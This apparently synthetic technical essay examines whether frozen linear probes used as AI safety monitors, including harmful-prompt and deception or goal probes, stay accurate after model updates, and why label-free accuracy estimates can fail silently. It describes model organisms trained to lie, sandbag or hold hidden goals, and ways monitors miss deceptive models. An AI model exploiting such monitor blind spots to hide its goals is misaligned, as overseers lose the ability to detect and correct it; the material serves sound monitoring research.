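# Estimating a probe's accuracy on a drifted model without fresh labels

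## Goal probes, changing models and the missing labels

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally to predict some property, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful or whether the model is about to lie. Developers like probes as monitors because they need almost no extra compute. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the model has already computed the numbers while answering. Their findings informed the probes against misuse that Google deployed in public versions of Gemini.

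A probe fitted to one version of a model may become less accurate after further training, because the new version may represent the same information differently. The developer could check by collecting new examples, labelling them and counting the probe's mistakes. This is tedious for a probe that detects harmful prompts, but for a goal probe, which is supposed to detect the model's goals, intentions or beliefs, nobody may know the right labels. Some machine-learning methods use only unlabelled data to estimate a classifier's accuracy, or at least to warn that it has dropped. It is much less clear whether those methods can warn an operator that a probe needs correcting before it fails unnoticed.

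### Activations, scores and thresholds

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant offset. The probe flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. The score is the distance of x from a flat boundary, multiplied by the length of w, so moving x at right angles to w doesn't change the score (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*).

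In a simplified example where the activation has only two numbers, let w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A prompt with activation (3, 1) then scores 2×3 − 1 − 1 = 4. Suppose an operator has nine test prompts. The four harmful ones score 7, 5, 4 and 2, and the five benign ones score 3, 1, 0, −1 and −2. If the probe flags any prompt that scores 4 or above, it catches three of the four harmful prompts, a true-positive rate of 75%, and flags none of the benign ones, a false-positive rate of 0%. These two rates are the probe's operating point.

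AUROC, the most common measure of a probe's quality, uses no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 19 of them (the exception is a harmful prompt scoring 2 and a benign one scoring 3), so the AUROC is 0.95.

Now let further training shift every activation by the same small amount.

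| Shift in every activation | Change in every score | AUROC | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy on the nine prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.95 | 75% | 0% | 89% |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0.95 | 75% | 0% | 89% |
| (1, −1) | +3 | 0.95 | 100% | 40% | 78% |
| (−1, 1) | −3 | 0.95 | 25% | 0% | 67% |

The shift by (1, 2) is the largest of the three, but it doesn't change the probe's scores because it is orthogonal to w. The two smaller shifts badly degrade the operating point but leave the AUROC unchanged.

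Operators usually pick the threshold from the false-positive rate. In the scenario from *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), the operator sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of benign prompts. When a new release replaces the model, the operator keeps the same probe and threshold and still assumes that the rate is 1%. The guardrail has failed closed if the flagged share of benign prompts at least doubles, and failed open if it falls to half or less.

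This is a silent failure because the probe's error rates have changed, but the operator still assumes the old ones and nothing in normal operation contradicts them. The frozen probe still returns a score for every prompt, and a rise or fall in alarms could simply reflect a change in the number of attacks.

An update can do more harm than a uniform shift if it rotates the direction along which the two classes differ, because w is then misaligned with that direction and the ranking gets worse too. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the performance that frozen probes had lost. This suggests that the information is usually still in the model, but the old weights no longer extract it.

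### What a goal probe reads, and who says so

A goal probe can work only if the model contains something goal-like to read. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning to define a goal as a state that the model commits to before it acts, can realise by different means, and maintains while it acts. They gave a coding model prompts that listed two to four sub-tasks and stopped it just before it began the next one. A second run of the same model, given the outputs of 122 attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another), could describe the coming sub-task about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line, and over 90% of the time three tokens before the code for it began. Transplanting the same signal while the model worked in a different programming language usually triggered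 the same operation.

This is decent evidence that models hold intentions in a readable form before they act on them. But the prompt had stated these intentions, so the experimenters could check every reading against a list. A safety team wants a probe for goals that nobody wrote down. Such probes also rely on a hidden goal conflicting with the stated one. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that a model which believes its harmful aim is right may have no such conflict for a probe to detect.

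The easiest way to get training labels is to give the model contrasting instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) follows a recipe in which the model receives either "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The experimenter then supplies the same factual statement as the model's response in both cases, drops the last five tokens so that the probe cannot detect whether the full statement is true, and trains a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model received.

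The label records the instruction, and whether it also records an intention is a matter of interpretation. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different configurations and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, against 2.5% for the choice of facts. They conclude that the pairs capture intent rather than content, but the result is equally consistent with the probe learning whatever the instruction happens to put into the activations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model playing a deceptive character on request may not mean to mislead anyone. On one benchmark of lies told under pressure, the probe trained with the default instruction pair scored an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

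A more laborious source of labels is a model trained to have a known goal, called a model organism. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) wrote system prompts that each described a hidden behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at maths questions in English. They recorded a model acting under each prompt, had a second model tidy the transcripts, and fine-tuned the original model on the result with the prompt removed. The experimenter should then know the model's goal, but training may have instilled only a reflex. When Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing organisms, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were nominally lying about.

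Their own organisms did better. They trained some to believe that the user was a woman (or a man) and to deny knowing it, then gave them unrelated tasks that would reveal the belief, such as a French translation whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms built on the newer of two base models acted on the hidden belief in 78% of such cases. Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can validate only organisms whose lies are visible in at least some setting.

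The remaining source of labels is what the model does next. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one AI agent spends up to 20 rounds pressing another, the target, to reveal a secret that its operator has told it to keep. The probe reads the target's activation just before the target writes anything, and the label is whether the text it then writes contains the secret. A string match gives exact labels of this behaviour without requiring a theory of the model's mind. At a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught 82% of the leaking ones in held-out episodes with Qwen3-32B. It also fired on disclosures that the rules allowed, so Raghav concludes that it detects upcoming disclosure more than rule violation. A classifier that only counted words in the latest message did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.96 against the probe's 0.98.

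### Three things an update can change

Machine learning has standard terms for the ways data can change between training a classifier and using it. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes them by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and classes y changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input stays the same, for example when a bank's customers start shopping abroad but the same behaviour still indicates fraud. In prior probability shift, the classes become more or less common but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, as when an epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms. In concept shift, the relation between input and class changes.

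Nearly all of this work studies a fixed classifier whose inputs change. Kramár and colleagues describe a typical case in which probes trained on short prompts do badly on very long ones, even though the underlying Gemini model is the same.

A model update reverses this. The prompts can stay the same, but the function that converts them into activations changes. If the update keeps the architecture, layer 12 of the old model corresponds to layer 12 of the new one, so anyone with both sets of weights can run the same prompt through both models and compare the activations directly. A bank has no equivalent way to test how last year's customers would have behaved in this year's economy.

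The matched pairs matter because an update moves the activations and may also change which class goes with a given activation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention this combination of shifts only for completeness, and consider it "impossible to solve".

For a probe on an updated model, their categories can be recast as three questions. One is where the model encodes the property. If further training moves or rotates the activations, a frozen w may miss a distinction that the model still makes, or it may still work. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17° to 35° in the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts, with hardly any loss of ranking.

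Another is how often the property occurs. The share of prompts that are harmful depends on users, and updating the model has little effect on it, but further training can easily change how often a model intends to deceive. Suppose a probe has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the update changes neither. If one case in 100 is deceptive, about 45% of the probe's alarms are correct. If the rate drops to one in 10,000, fewer than 1% are.

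Finally, whether an answer should be labelled deceptive depends on what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it so hard to shake out of the role that they think the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect went away. An updated model might not share its predecessor's belief, in which case the same answer to the same prompt would change from honest to deceptive. Smith and colleagues warn that a deception test that works for one model may not work for another.

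An operator who sees only unlabelled scores cannot easily tell these changes apart. If the probe starts flagging twice as much traffic, the activations may have shifted, the model may be deceiving people more often, or it may be doing something new that the probe's old weights misclassify as deception.

### Labels about prompts and labels about models

XSTest is a public set of 450 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. These labels don't depend on the model, so after an update, the owner of a harmful-prompt probe can run the stored prompts through the new model, score them with the frozen probe and count the errors against the old labels.

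The statement "This model intends to deceive" is different because its truth depends on the model and the occasion. Even if it was true of the old model, the update may have made it false.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make a closely related distinction in *Telling FIBS*. They try to detect statements that a model makes while believing them false. They call such a falsehood contextual when the transcript itself contains the evidence, as when a tool reports one thing and the assistant tells the user another. Because these labels do not depend on the model, the team could assemble 163,016 transcripts and use them on many models. They call every other knowing falsehood introspective, because labeling it requires knowing what the model believes. In their clearest example, two models deny having the same hidden goal and their transcripts look alike, but only one of them has the goal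 and is therefore lying.

The label can even change within one model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At the same threshold, their probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. They suggest that the persona free users meet may "believe" it has no such goal.

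To label introspective cases, researchers either ask the model a question ten times without pressure and keep the question only if all ten answers agree, or rely on knowing what someone trained the model to believe. Neither kind of evidence remains reliable once the model changes. The neutral questions have to be asked again, and further training may have erased the trained belief. Either way, the operator has to collect fresh labels, which they were hoping to avoid.

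The sources of goal-probe labels don't fit neatly on either side of this divide. Contrasting instructions are text, so an experimenter can put the same sentences under the same two instructions in the new model without relabelling them. If the frozen probe still separates them, it still detects which instruction was in force, but its link to real intentions is as uncertain as before. Labels from behaviour do expire, but they can be easy to renew, since the experimenter can rerun the scenario with the new model and search its output for the secret. This only helps if the new model sometimes leaks the secret, and a model that has learned to wait for a better moment would supply no positive examples.

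"No fresh labels" describes two different situations. Shire and Kim write that after an update, the operator of a harmful-prompt probe has the new weights, the benign prompts that set the threshold, those prompts' old scores, and unlabelled traffic. If the operator also kept the labelled harmful prompts, re-scoring them takes only computing time, and the main doubt is whether stored prompts still resemble what users send. The operator of a goal probe may hold the same files, but their labels describe the model as it was before the update.

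Most of the direct evidence on frozen probes comes from the easier case, where the labels describe the prompt. Shire and Kim, Tsatsos and Duan all used such labels. Even Duan's refusal-compliance monitor, one of four, uses XSTest's safe and unsafe labels, although its name suggests labels that describe the model's behavior.

### What to estimate, and what an alarm should set off

A check on a frozen probe can measure its ranking, its error rates at the threshold, or its accuracy, and these measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same update. An operator can use ranking to judge whether the probe is worth saving. In the table above, the AUROC never changed, so a new threshold would have fixed the probe in each case. Ranking doesn't measure how the probe currently affects users, which depends on the two error rates.

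Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the usual target of label-free methods, but it is a poor guide when what the probe should catch is rare. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, a probe that never fires is 99% accurate. At the rates in the table, the probe's accuracy is 99.75% before the update and 99.25% after the shift that lets three of the four harmful prompts through.

The false-positive rate is also easier to estimate than the true-positive rate, because it needs only benign examples. Even for a goal probe, answers to ordinary instructions can stand in for these. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds on such answers, for example to requests for tips on staying healthy, where it is reasonable to presume that the model is honest. An update to the model could in principle make that false, but the presumption seems fairly safe. Estimating the true-positive rate requires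 known cases of the model intending harm, which the operator lacks.

The alarm's value depends on what the operator does when it goes off. Duan recommends re-checking the probe by default after any fine-tuning, and trying repairs in order of effort. The first is realignment, in which the operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. If that fails, the operator adjusts the scores, then uses a few labels, and retrains from scratch only as a last resort, because retraining means collecting labelled prompts and extracting activations again. This order is sensible for a harmful-prompt probe, and an oversensitive alarm does little damage there, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary re-scoring run.

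Every repair to a goal probe that avoids new labels assumes that the old labels still apply. Realignment can restore the reading that the old probe would have given, and a new threshold can restore its false-positive rate, but if the update changed the model's goals, both will make an outdated probe appear to work. After an alarm on a goal probe, someone should therefore examine the new model's behaviour and collect at least a few fresh labels before changing the threshold.

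## How often frozen probes fail after an update

Whether to re-check a probe after every update depends on how often updates break probes. To measure this, Duan trained linear probes on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in twelve routine ways, and scored the same test prompts again.

The probes monitored four properties. One detected harmful prompts, one detected personal data, and one monitored refusal using XSTest. The fourth separated high-stakes from low-stakes situations in prompts that Duan built from templates.

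Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs less memory. The other seven were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on called an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. Duan trained adapters for following instructions, refusing harmful requests and removing personal data from text, and tested each one first as an add-on and then merged permanently into the weights. For the last update, QLoRA, Duan trained a safety adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits.

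Two models, four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five random subsamples of the training data make 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them, since three of the quantized versions didn't exist for Gemma. A cell had a "big drop" if the frozen probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and an "operational failure" if the AUROC ended below 0.70. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update.

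All of these labels describe the prompt and stay valid after the update, so Duan could measure every drop in accuracy by re-scoring an old test set. That isn't possible for a goal probe, and this benchmark doesn't show how often goal probes fail.

### Quantization is mostly harmless and fine-tuning is not

None of the 840 quantized cells was an operational failure, and between 0.8% and 3.3% had a big drop, depending on the method. The rate of big drops was 43% with LoRA, whether or not the adapter was merged, and 54% with QLoRA. About one fine-tuned cell in seven fell below 0.70. With the cut-off for a big drop set anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate stays under 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, so they change its activations very little, while fine-tuning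 doesn't have that constraint.

The fine-tuning rates are less precise than the 1,680 cells suggest, because those cells come from only eight training runs, all with small adapters. Merged and unmerged adapters give almost the same model and broke almost the same probes, and the five subsamples vary only the probe's training data. When Duan repeated the safety adapter's training with three random seeds, the median drop varied by at most 0.024. This suggests that the seed matters little for that adapter, but it doesn't show how much results would vary with other training data or longer runs.

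The choice of monitor mattered about as much as the choice of update.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.95 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% | 50–54% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% | 28–31% |
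| Refusal (XSTest) | 0.99 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% | 8–12% |

The last column isn't in the paper but can be calculated from its published counts. A third of each monitor's cells are quantized, and only 16 of those cells across all four monitors had a big drop. This column is more useful than the pooled rates to an operator who has just fine-tuned a model, because updates that do almost nothing lower those rates.

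The personal-data probe also accounts for 179 of the 231 operational failures, partly because it started closest to the 0.70 threshold. Duan suggests that fine-tuning easily displaces the directions of such narrow features, and that some of the adapters directly retrained how the model handles personal data. Direct retraining can't be the full explanation, because in a later experiment the probe lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, including fine-tuning for safety.

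AUROC can also understate the damage. The high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 AUROC in the median cell, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. That figure assumes a suitable threshold for the new model, and a frozen threshold can become unsuitable even when AUROC doesn't fall.

The refusal monitor may be less safe than it looks in this table. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also trained ordinary probes on XSTest and then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The probes' AUROC, averaged over the same six layers, fell by 0.048 to 0.098, which is around or above Duan's threshold for a big drop. One of the two models was the same Qwen2.5-7B. The difference in fine-tuning data seems the most likely reason for the disagreement. If so, a probe that stayed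 accurate after one round of fine-tuning could still fail after the next.

In Duan's main experiment, the probes read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. In a small check on 12 cells, probes that read the response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for those that read the prompt. Several deception probes, including those of Natarajan and colleagues, read the response, so the main results may understate their losses.

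### Predicting which probes will fail

Re-checking every probe takes work, so Duan tried to predict how much each probe would degrade before testing the updated model. The predictor uses what an operator already knows about each cell: the model, the monitored property, the layer, the type of update, how well the probe did on the old model, and whether the fine-tuning targets the monitored property. It also uses geometric features from the old model, such as the length of the probe's weight vector and the distance between the average activations of the two classes. Duan trained standard regression methods (elastic net and three kinds of tree ensemble) to predict the change in AUROC from these features.

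If the test cells were a random sample, a predictor could do well by memorising near-duplicates, such as the same probe trained on a different subsample. Duan therefore also held out whole groups, for example every cell with a particular update.

Duan compared the learned predictors with eight lookup tables. A typical table predicts that a probe's drop will equal the average drop in the training cells for probes with the same update, layer and monitor. If holding out a group leaves no training cells with that combination, the table uses a coarser average. Duan scored each method by the rank correlation between predicted and actual drops within the held-out group, where 1 means a perfect ordering. The criterion, fixed in advance, was that the best learned predictor should beat the best table by at least 0.05 in two of the four tests.

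| Held-out group | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

It passed in three. The second row is the most useful to an operator who has just fine-tuned a model, because every held-out cell there has the same update and the predictor has to tell fragile probes from robust ones. When the held-out group is a monitor or a model, it includes both quantized and fine-tuned cells, so the predictor can get a good part of the correlation just by ranking fine-tuning as worse than quantization. In Duan's simulation of a limited budget, re-checking the 30% of cells with the highest predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives.

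The learned predictor missed the margin on an unseen model. The benchmark has only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and predict the other. This is weak evidence about how well a predictor trained on more models would do. For now, an operator who moves to a model that nobody has benchmarked would do nearly as well with a table of averages.

A more basic problem for the owner of a goal probe is that the predictor is trained on measured drops, and measuring a drop takes labels on the updated model. They would have to train it on other people's labelled probes and hope that the pattern holds for their own. The held-out monitor is the closest test of that, and it passed the threshold by only 0.003, with 16 combinations of method and features tried against eight tables. All four monitors were also of the easy kind. Duan treats the ranking as a way to decide what to re-measure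 first and warns against using it in place of re-measurement. A goal probe's owner can't re-measure without fresh labels, so they would know only which probe to worry about.

### Did the signal move or disappear?

In the 42 cells where Duan retrained probes, retraining recovered a median of 0.981 of the lost performance. For example, if a probe's AUROC had dropped from 0.95 to 0.85, that recovery would bring it back to about 0.948. The signal in these cells had mostly moved rather than disappeared, which suggests that the information usually survives an update.

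Other work on fine-tuning supports this. *Feature Drift* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recurring features. Features learned from a base model reconstructed the chat version's activations about as well as the base model's, but some of them responded to different inputs in the chat version, such as harmful instructions. A project abstract from MATS, a research training programme, partly attributes the poor transfer of probes from base to fine-tuned models to simple transformations of the activation space.

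Fine-tuning is unlikely to erase a property of the prompt such as harmfulness, because the words that make the prompt harmful are still in the input, and a retrained probe can use anything in the new model's activations that correlates with them. A model's goal is not tied to the input in this way, so further training can remove it and leave nothing for a retrained probe to detect.

Heavier training can leave a larger gap even for prompt properties. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. Their probe read the right task from the activation at the end of the question. As a 7-billion-parameter model went through reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell at every checkpoint, from 86.4%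 to 71.4%. Probes refitted at each checkpoint ended at 79.2%, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The model's own accuracy on the task also fell, from 59% to 51% with ten pairs in the list, so the model may have lost some of the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their comparison can't distinguish lost information from a rotated representation, and it covers a single training run.

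They also followed another model, OLMo-2-7B, through the usual stages of post-training. Refitted probes scored 78.7% on the base model and 95.3% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, then levelled off through preference training and reinforcement learning. The model's errors also changed most at the first stage, falling from 194 in 400 to 58, and then to 48. Because they refitted the probes each time, these results don't show how a frozen probe would have done. They do suggest that supervised fine-tuning changes the model most, and that a probe built on a base model most needs checking after that stage.

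If a probe and a model's own answers start to disagree after an update, the probe may still be fine and the model's way of answering may have changed, so comparing the two is not a reliable substitute for labels. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open base models and their post-trained versions. Refitted probes could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly, yet several of the base models answered badly until post-training repaired their answers. When the question was whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers less accurate in 14 of 18 comparisons, although probes still separated the two kinds of text well.

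### Mapping new activations back to the old ones

If the signal has only moved, realignment may be able to move it back by mapping new activations to old ones. Duan recommends this as the first repair. Duan fitted the maps on unlabelled prompts not used to test the probes.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that had degraded enough to need it. A repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or bring it back above 0.70, but the results far exceeded these criteria. The personal-data probe returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the harmful-prompt probe to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the benefit comes from matching the two models prompt by prompt.

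The more demanding repairs were never needed, so Duan has no evidence about when they would be. The updates were also small, and a map can only recover information that the new activations still contain. Realignment would probably also fall short after a run like the one Ravulapalli and Chadha followed, where even refitting recovered only half of the loss.

The operator of a goal probe can do all of this except confirm that it worked. Duan fitted one map for each layer and used it for all the monitors there, so an operator could partly check the map by testing it on a harmful-prompt probe at the same layer, using stored labels. If the map fails to restore that probe, there is no reason to trust it for the goal probe. Success would be weaker evidence, because the map might restore the directions that matter for harmful prompts but distort others.

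### Probes built from similarities to anchors

Bakker and Louizos avoid the need for a fitted map by giving the probe different inputs. They pick a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and record the model's activations on them. For a new input, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector u and compute its angle to the corresponding vector v of each anchor:

angle = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

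With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 angles, and the probe is trained on these lists. The lists are the same length even for models with different numbers of layers or activations of different lengths, so a probe trained on one model can run on another without new labels.

In the XSTest experiment, which used six layers, anchoring made probes much more robust to refusal fine-tuning. Ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC after the fine-tuning, while anchored probes lost 3.3 to 4.2 points on the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.1 to 1.2 points on the 7-billion-parameter model.

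It is less clear that the anchors cause the improvement. When Bakker and Louizos computed the angles from one layer at a time, the anchored probes on the larger model did worse than ordinary ones in all four conditions, losing up to 13 points. Much of the gain may come from pooling layers, which makes damage in one of them matter less. For the pooled probes, running the anchors through the updated model made little difference in most cases and was clearly worse in some, although one might expect prompts and anchors to then shift together and keep the same angles. The best results came from comparing new activations with the anchors' old ones.

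Anchored probes can work even on a model from a different developer. When Bakker and Louizos used the other labelled models to choose which probe to transfer, the transferred probe kept on average at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of an anchored probe trained on the target model. But transfer can fail. One probe reads the first 128 tokens of a solution to a maths problem and predicts whether the final answer will be right. When transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it scored an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.79, so the model did contain the information. Bakker and Louizos could discover this failure only because maths problems come with an answer key, and no equivalent exists for a model's intentions.

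## Estimating accuracy from a probe's own confidence

Without fresh labels, a probe's accuracy can be estimated from its own confidence. A logistic-regression probe turns its score s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so at a score of 2 it assigns an 88% probability that the prompt is harmful. If the probe is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right, they can be used to estimate its accuracy. For example, a calibrated probe that is 88% sure of each of 100 verdicts should get about 12 of them wrong. But the model update that makes the probe less accurate may also damage its calibration.

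### Three estimates from the same ten scores

A probe's confidence in a verdict is the probability it gives to the class it chose: p if it flags the prompt and 1 − p if it doesn't. The simplest estimate of accuracy, average confidence, is the mean of this number over the new unlabelled data. A second method, difference of confidences, allows for a probe that was already over- or underconfident before the update:

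estimate = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. ATC counts the examples above a confidence cutoff instead of averaging confidence across examples. The operator sets the cutoff so that the share of old labelled examples above it equals the probe's known accuracy on them. The estimated accuracy on new unlabelled data is the share of examples above the same cutoff.

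Suppose a probe gives ten verdicts on the old model and ten on the new one.

| Data | Confidence in each verdict | Average | Above 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, labelled | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.78, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55 | 0.82 | 8 of 10 |
| New model, unlabelled | 0.98, 0.96, 0.91, 0.86, 0.77, 0.68, 0.63, 0.60, 0.57, 0.54 | 0.75 | 6 of 10 |

From the old labels, the operator knows that the probe got eight of the ten verdicts right. The two wrong verdicts had confidences of 0.88 and 0.55. A cutoff of 0.65 leaves eight examples above it, which matches the accuracy of 80%. One of those eight is an error, and one correct verdict lies below the cutoff, but ATC only requires the number of errors above the cutoff to equal the number of correct verdicts below it.

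On the new model, average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 75%, difference of confidences gives 80 − (82 − 75) = 73%, and ATC gives 60%. We can't tell from the scores alone which estimate is closest to the true accuracy.

ATC depends only on the order of the confidences. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides every score by the same constant, changes the first two estimates but leaves ATC's the same for a two-class probe. In 2022, Garg and colleagues found ATC two to four times as accurate as earlier methods across a range of image and text benchmarks. They tested fixed classifiers on changed inputs, such as corrupted images or new subpopulations.

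### A probe can fail open and become more confident

A model update can cause a kind of shift that all three methods handle badly. In the earlier example, the four harmful prompts scored 7, 5, 4 and 2, the five benign prompts scored 3, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the probe flagged anything scoring 4 or above. Placing the boundary at 3.6 gives the same verdicts, and each score's distance from the boundary gives a confidence for that verdict. Suppose an update then adds the same amount to every score.

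| Change in every score | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| +3 | 85% | 88% | 89% | 78% |
| −3 | 92% | 95% | 89% | 67% |

After the shift of −3, the probe misses three of the four harmful prompts, but its average confidence rises. Its confidence on the benign prompts increases because they have moved further from the boundary, and it also classifies two of the missed prompts as benign with fairly high confidence. ATC's accuracy estimate stays the same because exactly one of the nine examples lies close to the boundary both before and after the shift.

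Nine prompts are very few, and ATC's estimate would rarely stay exactly the same on real data. But the direction of the error is more general because most traffic is benign. Any update that pushes benign scores away from the threshold therefore tends to raise average confidence, even if it also moves harmful prompts' scores across it.

The same imbalance can hide poor calibration on the rare class even before any update. Biswas, cited by Shire and Kim, found that detectors of prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in a model's input) had poorly calibrated scores on attacks from the start, and that a calibration error pooled over all prompts can hide this.

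### Two worlds with the same activations

A better formula can't remove the problem, because unlabelled data don't determine accuracy. Suppose an operator runs 100 cases through an updated model, and 80 fall far from the frozen probe's boundary while 20 fall close to it. The probe could be right about all 100. But the update could also have changed what activations near the boundary represent, so that the 20 close cases have the opposite labels to the ones the probe predicts. The probe would then be right about only 80, even though every activation would be the same.

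A method that uses no fresh labels estimates accuracy from the old labelled data and the new activations. Both are identical in the two worlds, so the estimate is too. The probe's true accuracy is 100% in world A and 80% in world B, so the best compromise is an estimate of 90%, which is off by 10 points in both. Having a million cases, or using all 4,096 numbers in each activation instead of one score, wouldn't reduce this error. In general, if the probe is right about a share m of the cases in one world and wrong about them in the other, any such method is off by at least m/2 in one of the two worlds.

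This works even if the reversed labels are far from the boundary. Reversals are most plausible near it because a small change in the model's encoding could cause them there.

Garg and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the shift, identifying a classifier's accuracy on new data is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier for those data. Any method that works therefore relies on some assumption, stated or not. ATC relies on the assumption that there will still be as many errors above its cutoff as correct verdicts below it.

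The usual assumption in this field, covariate shift, would rule out world B, but a model update can violate it.

The owner of a harmful-prompt probe can also exclude world B by running today's traffic through the old model as well and comparing the old and new verdicts on each prompt. Whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so if the two verdicts agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If they differ on 3% of prompts, the probe's accuracy on that traffic can't have changed by more than 3 percentage points. This comparison requires the old weights and some computing time, but no labels.

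The bound doesn't apply to a goal probe. The probe may classify both models as "honest" when only the old one was, and then perfect agreement would hide a new error. The matched activations don't help either, since they could be the same whether or not the goal had changed.

*Rankings survive, scales drift*, an anonymous conference submission from October 2026, studies probes that predict the errors of a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. According to Shire and Kim's summary, post-training mostly shifts all the probe's scores together, so the ranking survives and re-centring the scores on unlabelled inputs can restore the scale. But the submission also shows that no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update.

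Suppose a probe predicts a model's errors, and its predicted error rate rises from 10% to 20% after the model is updated. The operator should re-centre the scores if they have merely drifted, but re-centring would erase a correct warning if the new model makes twice as many errors. Either change could produce the same unlabelled scores, so the operator can't tell from the scores alone whether to re-centre them.

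### How small was the drift in Sahoo's simulation?

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming figures on confidence. They trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from a language model's last-token activation, scaled to length 1. To simulate a model update, they perturbed the activations of 2,000 test comments by an amount σ and kept the classifier frozen.

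At around σ = 0.02, the AUROC fell from about 85% to 50%. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, which the paper's abstract reports as a 14% drop. Sahoo and colleagues found that 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8, though other figures in the paper imply a share of about 80%. When the classifier was 90% confident, it was right 56% of the time.

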